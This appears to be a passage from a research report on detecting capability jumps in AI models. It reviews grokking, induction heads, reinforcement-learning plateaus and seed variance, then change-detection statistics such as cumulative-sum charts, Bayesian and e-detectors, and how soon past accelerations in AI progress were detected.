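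Snell and colleagues also objected that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. A program for breaking into a computer system works only if every step succeeds. If it has ten independent steps and the chance of completing each rises from 80% to 95%, the program's overall success rate rises from about 11% to about 60%. This is a jump to the system's owner, even if the success rate per step rose smoothly. The score per step is still useful because it gives earlier warning.

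One can also measure the answer length that a model gets right half the time. In the formula above, that length is ln 2/ℓ, or about 3 tokens when p is 0.8 and 13.5 when p is 0.95. It is inversely proportional to the loss and grows with no flat stretch at the start. METR's time horizon is a length of this kind, so it avoids the steep rise that all-or-nothing scoring produces on tests whose tasks are all the same length.

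### Grokking

The results described so far compare models of different sizes or with different amounts of training. Other studies follow a single model through its training and find some much more abrupt changes.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers start again from zero after 96, as hours do on a clock. They trained it on half of all possible problems and tested it on the other half. The network answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, having memorised them. It made very little progress on the unseen problems until 100,000 steps, then reached near-perfect accuracy by about a million. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking.

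For much of the wait, from about step 100 to step 100,000, the loss on unseen problems rose, so anyone watching it would have wrongly concluded that the network was getting worse. The rise in accuracy is less sudden than the published graph suggests, because the graph's logarithmic scale compresses the later steps. The stretch from 100,000 steps to a million is nine tenths of the run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly defines grokking by the long delay between mastering the training problems and mastering new ones, not by how steep the final rise is.

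Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked at what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer network on 30% of all additions modulo 113. Accuracy on the remaining problems shot up after around 10,000 passes through the data. By taking the finished network apart, they found that it treats each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by combining rotations. Its score for a candidate answer c to the problem a + b is approximately a weighted sum of five terms of the form

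cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

each with a different whole number k. Every term reaches its maximum when c is the right answer. For wrong answers the five waves mostly cancel one another.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew this, they could go back to earlier stages of training and measure how much of the method was already in place. One of their measures keeps only the five waves and checks how well the network does with them. The other removes the waves and checks how much worse it does on the training problems. Both gave the same picture:

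- Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised its training problems and made no use of the waves.
- From pass 1,400 to 9,400, it gradually built the rotation method, while its accuracy on new problems hardly changed.
- From pass 9,400 to 14,000, it shed the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new problems rose steeply.

Weight decay, a standard part of training that constantly shrinks the parameters, drove the networks from memorising to the rotation method, which needs smaller parameters. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked.

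This is the best evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual cause, but it is of little practical help to a monitor, because the researchers needed the finished network to know what to look for and could not predict when the rise would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier stages. According to *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), when and why grokking occurs remains an open question.

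Grokking is also strongest in artificial conditions. Power and colleagues found it when training data were barely sufficient. With more data, accuracy on training problems and accuracy on new problems rose closer together. *Omnigrok* (2022) reproduced the effect on images of digits, film reviews and data about molecules, but it was weaker and needed an unusual training set-up. Li and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), have since reported something similar in large language models. During large-scale pretraining, the models began to generalise at different times in different subjects, often well after the training loss had levelled off. Averaging over subjects would make these separate rises look like one gradual rise.

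### Induction heads

The induction head, a small mechanism that continues repeated patterns, is a clearer case in ordinary language models. If a text has contained "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of the word that followed it, "Dursley".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 language models through training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses the earlier text. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss). It rose to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and stayed there. This means the models typically gave the correct 500th token at most 1.16 times the probability of the correct 50th token before the rise, and about 1.5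 times afterward. Induction heads formed during the same period, which for a large model came 1% to 2% of the way through training.

Models with a single layer cannot normally form induction heads, and they never showed the jump. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, single-layer models showed it too. In small models, disabling the induction heads removed much of the ability to learn from earlier text. The evidence for large models was weaker, because it rested on a correlation across only about 15 snapshots of training. Later studies of small models have strengthened the causal claim. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a simplified network using 19 quantities. Three of them were enough to build an induction head, and their growth drove the drop in loss.

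The induction-head transition was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Olsson and colleagues warn that this is unusual, because the loss averages over many thousands of tokens and an ability such as arithmetic affects so few of them that its effect on the curve would be too small to see. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a small model that abruptly went from producing fragments to producing whole words, a change that the training loss did not reveal.

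### Abrupt gains from reinforcement learning

More recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Developers now use this method heavily to teach models reasoning and programming.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do at all. The puzzles are based on an old browser game and use a programming language created for the study, so no model could have seen it before. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. A success rate of one in a thousand would have produced about a dozen successes.

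Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed because no attempt succeeded, so there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers therefore began by rewarding partial solutions, according to how many test cases a program passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with the rate of complete solutions still below 0.01%. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose quickly to almost 100% once the model found the key strategy.

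All-or-nothing scoring does not account for this jump. Under partial-credit training, the score for partial solutions rose early and levelled off while the model still produced almost no complete solutions, so someone monitoring that score would probably have concluded that the model was stuck. The researchers saw the same pattern with other models and other kinds of problem, but the puzzles were designed to be learnable through one decisive insight, unlike many real tasks.

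*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of when such jumps occur. A model that trains on tasks of mixed difficulty solves the easier ones first and builds on them. If the next level is much harder, its rewards come mainly from lucky guesses, which teach it nothing useful, and its success rate stays near zero for a long time. Once it begins to earn rewards for correct reasoning, it masters the level quickly. A developer could therefore produce a long plateau followed by a jump by leaving wide gaps between levels of difficulty.

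### One recipe, two outcomes

Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ because training starts from random parameters and presents the data in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Most studies of scale train only one or a few models at each size.

In one experiment from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that had failed. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, while the share of successful networks and the average score rose much more gradually.

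A plot of one network per size could show a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seed. The networks still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error. Networks below a minimum size never succeeded, so there was also a true threshold, but it was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

The team also tested real language models from the Qwen2.5 family. To imitate separate training runs with less compute, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values and retrained the model, 80 times for each mixture of data. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, the model with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One scored near zero because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected by chance. A model three times as large learned the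 format every time. Answering in the right format is a modest ability, and randomizing two layers is a rather artificial way to vary the seed, so the experiment gives only limited evidence about full-scale training. But the overall training losses of the 80 small models formed a single smooth peak, which gave no sign of the split.

Averaging over seeds hides this kind of split. If half the runs score 90% and half score 10%, the average is 50%, a score no run gets. But in some of the researchers' experiments the average jumped too, for example when they varied the share of training sentences that taught a rule of English grammar.

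A developer usually trains a large model only once, so it gets one draw from such a distribution. If an ability appears with a probability of 20% in one generation of models, 40% in the next and 60% in the third, independently each time, there is a 16% chance that the second generation has the ability and the third does not. In that case, a monitor who waits for the next model to confirm a surprising result would dismiss a correct reading as noise. Repeating the test on the same model avoids this mistake.

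### Predicting when an ability will appear

A jump in ability does less harm if someone expects it. Snell and colleagues tried to predict emergence from models that still scored at chance. They finetuned the models, meaning they trained them further on examples of one task, and found that this made abilities appear in weaker models. With more examples, the abilities appeared in even weaker ones.

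They described the score on a task by a flat line followed by a slope:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

Here B is the score at chance, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the pretraining loss at which improvement begins. With D finetuning examples, E follows

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants that they estimated from the weak models. To predict when the ability would appear without finetuning, they set D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. On four benchmarks the prediction for E was within 0.1 nats of the true value. In some cases they got there using models trained with only a quarter of the computing power at which the ability appeared. For a developer that quadruples its training computation every year, that would be a year's warning.

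The method has clear limits for safety monitoring. The researchers chose benchmarks on which emergence had already happened, so they knew there was something to predict. People monitoring a model must first think of the dangerous ability and have examples of it to finetune on. The formula also predicts only the point at which scores start to rise, not how fast or how far they will rise. But finetuning is useful even without the formula, because it is a form of elicitation. If a model fails a test when prompted but passes after finetuning on a few hundred examples, its successor may well pass with prompting alone.

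Another approach is to measure very low success rates precisely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that keeps sampling answers until one is correct. It can distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000, where an ordinary test would report zero for both. Testing small models this way has helped predict the performance of larger ones. The method works only if the success rate is above zero and rises steadily, so it would have been of little use for an ability that appeared as it did in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

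### Which jumps a monitor should expect

A jump probably comes from the choice of score if the indicator counts only complete answers, if the test is short, or if the models being compared are far apart in scale. To check, a monitor can give partial credit to earlier models' stored answers and run those models more times on the questions they failed. If those models were already improving, the underlying ability did not jump. Gradual improvement may still require the same response as a jump, because a model that can now complete a dangerous task is dangerous however it got there.

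Real jumps are most likely in narrow abilities that depend on one key method, especially when training rewards only complete success. The evidence for such jumps is strong in small models and weaker in the largest ones. Monitors should also expect some abilities to appear in one training run but not in a similar one. A change that takes days or weeks during training looks like a single jump to anyone who tests only finished models.

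Broad indicators will show much less of these abrupt jumps. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) summarises a 2023 proposal by Michaud and colleagues that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, and that the smooth overall curve is their sum. In an index that gave equal weight to 40 benchmarks, a leap from 10% to 90% on one benchmark would add only two points, which might be less than ordinary noise.

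## What is the fastest way to detect a change without too many false alarms?

Statisticians have developed rules for detecting changes since the 1920s, mostly for factories. For the simplest kind of change, they have proved which rule is fastest.

In the simplest case, readings scatter around one known level until an unknown moment, the changepoint, and around another known level afterwards. The errors are independent, with typical size σ. After each reading, the detector either sounds the alarm or waits for the next reading. Two averages describe its performance: γ, the number of readings before a false alarm if nothing changes, and the number of readings it needs to detect a real change. Raising the alarm threshold increases both, so a fair comparison of detectors holds γ fixed.

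*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the conflict between fast detection and few false alarms with a simulated series. The series shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, which is too little to see on a graph, and the detector raises an alarm 60 readings later. Halving the detector's threshold would make it react much sooner, but it also causes a false alarm at reading 112.

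### Three control charts

Walter Shewhart introduced the first control chart in 1924. It sounds the alarm when a single reading lies too far from the old level, usually more than 3σ, and it ignores all earlier readings. S. W. Roberts proposed the weighted-average chart in 1959. E. S. Page had published a third method, the cumulative sum, in 1954. For a monitor who watches for rises, its rule is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

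where x_t is the height of the latest reading above the old level, in units of σ, and k is a fixed allowance. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. While nothing changes, the allowance keeps pulling the sum back to zero. After a jump larger than k, the sum tends to climb.

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, use a simulated series of 19 readings in which the level rises by about one σ after the tenth. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum is at zero after reading 6 and then develops as follows:

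| Reading | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.5 | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| S | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

At reading 8, for example, 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 gives −0.1, so the sum goes back to zero. The alarm sounds at reading 16, the sixth after the change. The sum was last at zero at reading 10, which gives an estimate of when the change happened. That estimate is exactly right here, but it would often be off by a few readings.

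A weighted-average chart with weight 0.25 also raises an alarm at reading 16. Shewhart's chart raises no alarm in any of the 19 readings, because the highest is only 2.6σ above the old level.

### How long the charts take on average

The next table gives the average number of readings up to and including the alarm, so 1 means immediate detection. The figures for single readings and the cumulative sum come from JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide to statistical software. Those for the weighted average come from Lucas and Saccucci. All three charts are two-sided, so they detect falls as well as rises.

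| Size of jump | Single readings, limits at 3σ | Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Weighted average, weight 0.133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 33 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 5σ | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The comparison slightly favours the single-reading chart, because it has more false alarms. Moving its limits out to about 3.07σ would reduce these to one in 465 readings, to match the others, but it would then take 52 readings to detect a 1σ jump instead of 44. It would still detect a 3σ jump faster than the others, in 2.1 readings. The cumulative sum and the weighted average perform so similarly that Lucas and Saccucci advise choosing between them on practical grounds.

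Someone who tracks AI capabilities mainly cares about rises, so they can drop the lower limit, which roughly doubles the time between false alarms without changing the detection delays. The *XCHART Statement* page of SAS's documentation gives 931 readings between false alarms for a one-sided cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

With quarterly readings, one false alarm in 931 readings is one every 233 years, and monitoring can tolerate far more than that. Lowering h to 3 gives one false alarm in 118 readings, or 29 years, and detects a 1σ jump in 6.4 readings and a 3σ jump in 1.8. Lowering h to 2 gives a false alarm about every ten years and detects a 1σ jump in 4.5 readings. The choice of chart also matters less at h = 2. A single-reading chart with the same false alarm rate would detect a 1σ jump in 5.8 readings, whereas at the standard settings it is four or five times slower than the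 cumulative sum.

### The shortest possible delay

To find the limit on speed, one can measure how much evidence each reading carries. Suppose that the noise is normally distributed and that the jump, if it has happened, is δ times σ. A reading x is then more probable after the jump than before it by a factor whose logarithm is

δ(x − δ/2)

These logarithms add up over successive readings. The cumulative sum does this addition if k is set to half the jump, and it starts again from zero whenever the total turns against a change. After the jump, each reading adds on average

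I = δ²/2

which is the information per reading. Chance can also produce evidence for a change that never happened, but a total of ln A arises by chance from any given starting point with a probability of at most 1/A. Keeping false alarms down to one in γ readings therefore takes a threshold of about ln γ, and the evidence needs about ln γ / I readings to get there.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, turned this into a theorem. He judged each detector by its worst-case delay, in which the change comes at the worst moment and after the least helpful earlier readings. As γ grows, no detector can have a worst-case delay shorter than about ln γ / I, and the ratio of the cumulative sum's delay to this bound approaches 1. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that Page's cumulative sum is exactly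 optimal for any γ.

The distinction matters for short series. The next table covers one-sided charts with one false alarm in 100 readings. The cumulative sum figures are interpolated between SAS's values, with k set to half the jump.

| Size of jump | ln γ / I | Cumulative sum (shortest possible) | Single readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 9.2 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| 2σ | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 3σ | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

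So Lorden's formula is only a rough guide at this false alarm rate. It overstates the shortest delay for a 1σ jump by three readings. This error stays about the same size as γ grows, so it shrinks relative to the delay. For a 3σ jump, checking each reading on its own, as Shewhart's chart does, is about as good as any method. Pollak and Krieger, whose result Xie and colleagues cite, showed that Shewhart's chart has the highest chance of detecting a change at the first reading, so it is always the best method if only immediate detection counts.

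The formula is still useful for deciding what to improve. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 4.6 readings to the delay for a 1σ jump and half a reading for a 3σ jump. Halving the noise has a larger effect because it quadruples the information in each reading. It turns a 1σ jump into a 2σ jump, which cuts the shortest delay any rule can achieve from about six readings to just over two. With quarterly readings, the delay falls from about a year and a half to about seven months.

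*Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses the problem by fixing the acceptable delay first and then looking for the detector with the fewest false alarms. This suits safety monitoring, where people may know how late a warning can come but have no strong view on how many false alarms are too many. For example, if a warning of a 1σ jump must come within 6.4 quarterly readings on average, people have to accept a false alarm about every 29 years.

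### When the size of the jump is unknown

The cumulative sum needs a value for k, which depends on the size of the jump to be detected, and that size is rarely known in advance. Guessing too low delays detection much less than guessing too high. With one false alarm in about 930 readings, a chart tuned to 1σ jumps takes 2.6 readings to detect a 3σ jump, compared with a best possible 1.8. A chart tuned to 3σ jumps takes about 26 readings to detect a 1σ jump, compared with a best possible 10.4.

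Another option is to run two charts at once. Lucas and Saccucci recommend adding wide limits on single readings, at 4 to 4.5σ, to a weighted-average chart, so that it detects very large jumps immediately and still picks up small ones. The wide limits add few false alarms if the noise is normally distributed, but one faulty reading can trigger a false alarm.

For faulty readings, they describe a different safeguard, the two-in-a-row rule. The chart excludes a single reading beyond 4σ but sounds the alarm after two in a row. Unlike strict outlier rejection, the rule detects a very large jump, with a delay of only one reading. They don't recommend using it routinely, because frequent outliers indicate a measurement problem that should be fixed.

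Statisticians also have two general methods for changes of unknown size. The generalised likelihood ratio tries every possible starting date and size, and uses the combination that best explains the readings. If the noise is normally distributed, the best size for a given starting date is the average of the readings since then. In the series of 19 readings, the six readings from 11 to 16 average 1.35σ, so the evidence for a jump at reading 11 is 6 × 1.35² / 2, or about 5.5. The mixture method averages the evidence over many possible sizes, weighted by how plausible each one is. Both methods need a somewhat higher threshold than a detector designed for a known size, because considering more possible changes makes it more likely that noise will look like one of them.

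### The probability that a change has happened

The charts give a yes or a no, while Bayesian methods give a probability. Albert Shiryaev's rule starts from an assumed chance ρ that the change comes at any given reading. If p was the probability after the last reading, it first rises to q = p + (1 − p)ρ. The new reading then updates it to

qL / (qL + 1 − q)

where L is how many times more probable the reading is after the change than before it. If the assumptions hold, sounding the alarm when this probability passes a threshold gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

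Suppose a monitor expects 3σ jumps about once in 100 readings and sees a reading exactly 3σ above the old level. The likelihood ratio L is then e^4.5, or about 90, which raises the probability of a jump from 1% to 48%. A second such reading raises it to 99%. If the monitor had expected jumps once in 20 readings, the first reading would have raised the probability to 83%. This dependence on the starting assumption is the usual objection to Bayesian methods, but here it makes a real disagreement explicit. People who expect AI capabilities to jump often should react more strongly to a first surprising reading than people who don't.

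The calculation can also include faulty readings. If a faulty reading is as likely as a jump and equally likely to produce the same value, each has a 32% probability after the first reading, and the second reading distinguishes between them.

In 2007, Ryan Adams and David MacKay published a version for series that may change many times. It keeps a probability for every possible number of readings since the last change. With each new reading, that number either grows by one or resets to zero, and the possibilities that predicted the reading well gain probability. The method estimates each new level from the readings since the supposed change, so nobody has to specify the level in advance. A monitor could report, for instance, a 70% chance that the level changed within the last two readings.

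### Looking back over a whole series

Retrospective methods search a completed series for the point where it changed. Because they can use readings from long after the change, they date it more accurately than a live alarm does, but they are too slow to replace one.

The usual approach divides the series into segments, each with a constant level, and chooses the cuts that minimize the sum of the readings' squared distances from their segment's average, plus a penalty for each cut. Without the penalty, the best fit would put each reading in its own segment. In the series of 19 readings, the sum of squares is 22.5 with a single level and 12.0 with a cut after reading 10, the lowest value for any single cut. A common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adds the logarithm of the number of readings for each number estimated. A cut requires estimating two more numbers, a new level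 and a date, so its penalty is 5.9. The cut stays because it reduces the sum of squares by 10.5, which is more than the penalty.

With many readings, there are too many combinations of cuts to try them all. Binary segmentation makes the best single cut, then looks for further cuts within each piece. This is fast but can miss the best combination. PELT (pruned exact linear time) finds the best combination by discarding dates once they can no longer be part of it.

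Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, used two change-detection methods on saved versions of a language model in training to estimate when it began to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The methods often gave different results. In nine grammatical categories that the model learned late, segmentation put the change at step 6,994 of 30,800 on average, while a simpler method put it at step 20,367. The simpler method picks the step with the largest difference between the average before and the average after. It gives no extra weight to steps with many readings on both sides, and averages of a few readings are noisy, which probably explains why many of its estimates fall close to the beginning or end of training. An estimate from a single method is therefore weak evidence of when a change happened.

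A change in a trend's pace can be modeled with a broken line, which is two straight lines that meet at an unknown date. The break adds two parameters, a second slope and the date, so BIC selects the broken line over a single straight line only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by at least 26% with 20 readings, or 37% with 10.

The evidence for a change of pace starts small and builds up quickly. If each new reading lies a further s above the old trend, in units of σ, the information after n readings is roughly s²n³/6. Setting it equal to ln γ gives a delay of about

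n ≈ (6 ln γ / s²)^(1/3)

The formula predicts that eight times as much noise makes the delay four times as long. When Epoch AI tested a broken-line detector on simulated benchmark scores, the delay grew 4.1-fold on average. But the formula also predicts that a quadrupling of the pace would show up about twice as fast as a doubling, and in the simulations the two delays differed little.

At moderate noise, Epoch AI's detector found a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But in simulations without any acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Epoch AI therefore recommends using it to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate. A stricter rule would have reduced the false positives but taken longer to detect a real acceleration.

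### Detectors that need fewer assumptions

To set the threshold of a classical chart, one has to know how the readings behave before the change, including the size and shape of the noise. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed detectors that need much less. The idea comes from gambling. Imagine that a new gambler arrives before each reading with one dollar and bets that the readings will be higher than the old level allows. As long as nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so no gambler can expect to gain. After n readings, the gamblers' total wealth M is therefore n dollars on average, or less. Formally, an e-detector is any non-negative quantity M with

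E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule τ for stopping, as long as there is no change. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α, the average number of readings before a false alarm is at least 1/α. The proof takes one line: M is at least 1/α when the alarm sounds, and its average at that moment can't exceed the average number of readings so far.

For example, suppose a model has passed at most half of a stream of tasks, and the gamblers multiply their money by 1.5 after each pass and by 0.5 after each failure. At a success rate of one half, they break even on average. If the model then passes every task, their total grows to 1.5, 3.75, 7.1, 12.2 and so on, and exceeds 100 at the ninth task. An alarm set at 100 will run for at least 100 tasks on average before a false alarm. This holds even if the results are not independent, as long as the chance of passing the next task is never more than one half,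 whatever has happened so far.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points, and that an average difference of −1 or worse meant the team was still in its old form. They set α to 0.001, which allows at most one false alarm in more than ten seasons. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

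The guarantee usually slows detection somewhat, because a detector that allows for every possible shape of noise needs more evidence than one that correctly assumes a particular shape. This is a serious problem for short series.

### Detectors on data from language models

Most published uses of these methods on AI data monitor a deployed system for changes in its behaviour, with hundreds or thousands of readings. The most common mistake is to repeat an ordinary significance test after each new reading. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested this practice on streams of evaluation results judged by another model. The test was set to a 5% error rate, but it gave false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A properly calibrated method related to the cumulative sum kept to its error rate but missed a subtle real change that a betting-type detector found.

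*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial model services over more than four months. It uses a very strict threshold, reporting a change only when the measured difference is at least 12 standard deviations above its running average. With more than half a million checks, a threshold of three standard deviations would have produced about 700 false alarms even if the noise had been normally distributed. A monitor with hourly readings can be this strict because waiting for a few more readings takes only hours.

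Gradual changes take longer to detect. In an experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a question-answering model's error rate passed its allowed limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, about 30 steps sooner than with a method that used only the few available human labels.

Detectors perform poorly on short series, which are the closest match to capability monitoring. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) ran detectors on short series of language-model sessions with a known switch. With false alarms limited to 5%, the best setting detected 6.7% of the switches, which is hardly better than chance. In longer dialogues, one detector used the first 40 turns to establish what was normal, so it could not have reacted to a change at turn 34. For one of the measures, most settings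 had no workable threshold because the dialogues that were meant to stay stable also deteriorated.

### Where capability monitoring breaks the assumptions

An indicator of AI capability usually has only tens of readings, and the monitor has to estimate both the old level and the noise's standard deviation, σ, from that same short series. An estimate of σ from ten readings is typically off by about 23%. If it is too low by that much, limits meant to be at 3σ are really at 2.3σ, and false alarms come every 47 readings on average instead of every 370.

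Readings also arrive at uneven intervals. Control charts measure delay in readings, but a policy usually sets deadlines in months. If each release provides one reading, there may be three readings in one month and then none for half a year. A cumulative sum that needs four readings may therefore react within weeks or only after a year.

Successive models are not independent either, because they often share a developer, training data or a base model, and their scores share the errors of the test. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further step, the sum of many errors has three times the variance it would have if they were independent. The cumulative sum then crosses its threshold by chance much more often than the tables indicate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for changes in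 how each reading depends on the earlier ones. This approach is right in principle, but learning the normal dependence takes even more data.

A new version of a test can create a changepoint, as METR's change of task suite did for GPT-5. Rerunning a few old models on the new version gives an estimate of the offset between versions, and the chart can then restart. Lucas and Saccucci describe giving the chart a head start by setting its sum halfway to the threshold. If the level has already risen by 1σ when the chart starts, the alarm then comes after 6.4 readings instead of 10.4, while false alarms become only slightly more frequent, at one every 430 readings instead of every 465.

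The assumption of a stable level before the change is the hardest to satisfy, because the indicators keep rising. A chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index would therefore have to show each reading's distance from the expected trend, and any error in the trend's slope accumulates. Suppose the index rises by 3.85 points a quarter, the fitted trend rises by 3.5, and σ is 3 points. After ten quarters, the expected reading is 3.5 points above the trend, which is more than a 1σ jump. Even without noise, a cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would sound the alarm in the fourteenth quarter, although the index's pace had never changed.

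Refitting the trend with every new reading prevents these false alarms, but it can also hide real changes. If the trend line always covers the last eight quarters and the pace doubles, then two years later the line's slope has doubled too, and new readings look normal. A line fitted once, to a fixed period, would still show the change. This choice matters for the test proposed in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which fits a trend line to each company's scores, preferably on the Epoch index, and then checks whether a model breaks the trend.

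## How soon were past changes in AI progress detected?

In Epoch AI's simulations, a broken-line detector found a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But analysts needed more than a year to show that real AI progress had sped up in 2024, and about a year to show that it had sped up at Anthropic in late 2025, although people noticed signs of both much earlier.

### The acceleration of 2024

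Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Its best estimate for the date of the change is 8 April 2024. The data include a model from 17 December 2025, so Epoch AI must have published the finding more than 20 months after that date.

By then the data covered four years and 149 models, but only 17 had set a new record, about one every three months. Epoch AI fitted a line with one break, trying 5,000 dates for the break and keeping the one that fit best. BIC favoured this line over a single straight one by a factor of 5.7, which would raise someone's confidence in a break from 50% to 85%. When Epoch AI resampled the record models 2,000 times, the single straight line had the better BIC in about a fifth of the samples.

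Epoch AI's researchers described the method behind the index only in 2025, so nobody could have watched the index rise in 2024. This explains part of the delay, separately from any statistical cause.

METR had a suitable indicator sooner. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". They had tested 13 models from six years, but the evidence for an acceleration came from only about half a dozen of them. Another check in the same paper suggested no large acceleration, since growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of growth since 2019 when they left out the very short tasks.

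Epoch AI later dated the break in METR's series to October 2024 and estimated the speed-up at 40%. If that date is right, the hint came five months after the break. Ten months after the break, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt judged progress to be perhaps 50% faster than before and saw no very large jumps. METR published its update in January 2026, 15 months after the estimated break, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023.

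### Eight curves tested on later data

A broken line that fits the data better than a straight line doesn't prove that progress changed abruptly, because it might have accelerated smoothly. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves on four indicators: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index it built from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools.

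| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The pace is constant |
| Separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and their own pace |
| Broken line | The pace changes once, at an unknown date, if BIC favours a break |
| Log-augmented line | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | The pace rises with a power of time |
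| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | The pace grows without limit as a certain date approaches |

Because a flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a stiff one, Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the early models only, predicted the scores of all models released in the following six months, and measured the typical error. Then it added one more model to the early group and repeated the test. For ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024.

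Epoch AI also prepared each dataset in four ways. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, so that a period with many releases would not count more than one with few. Epoch AI then tested whether dropping single models, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, changed which curve fit best.

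Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the trend for other models and then improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual indicators nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could easily have missed a real break.

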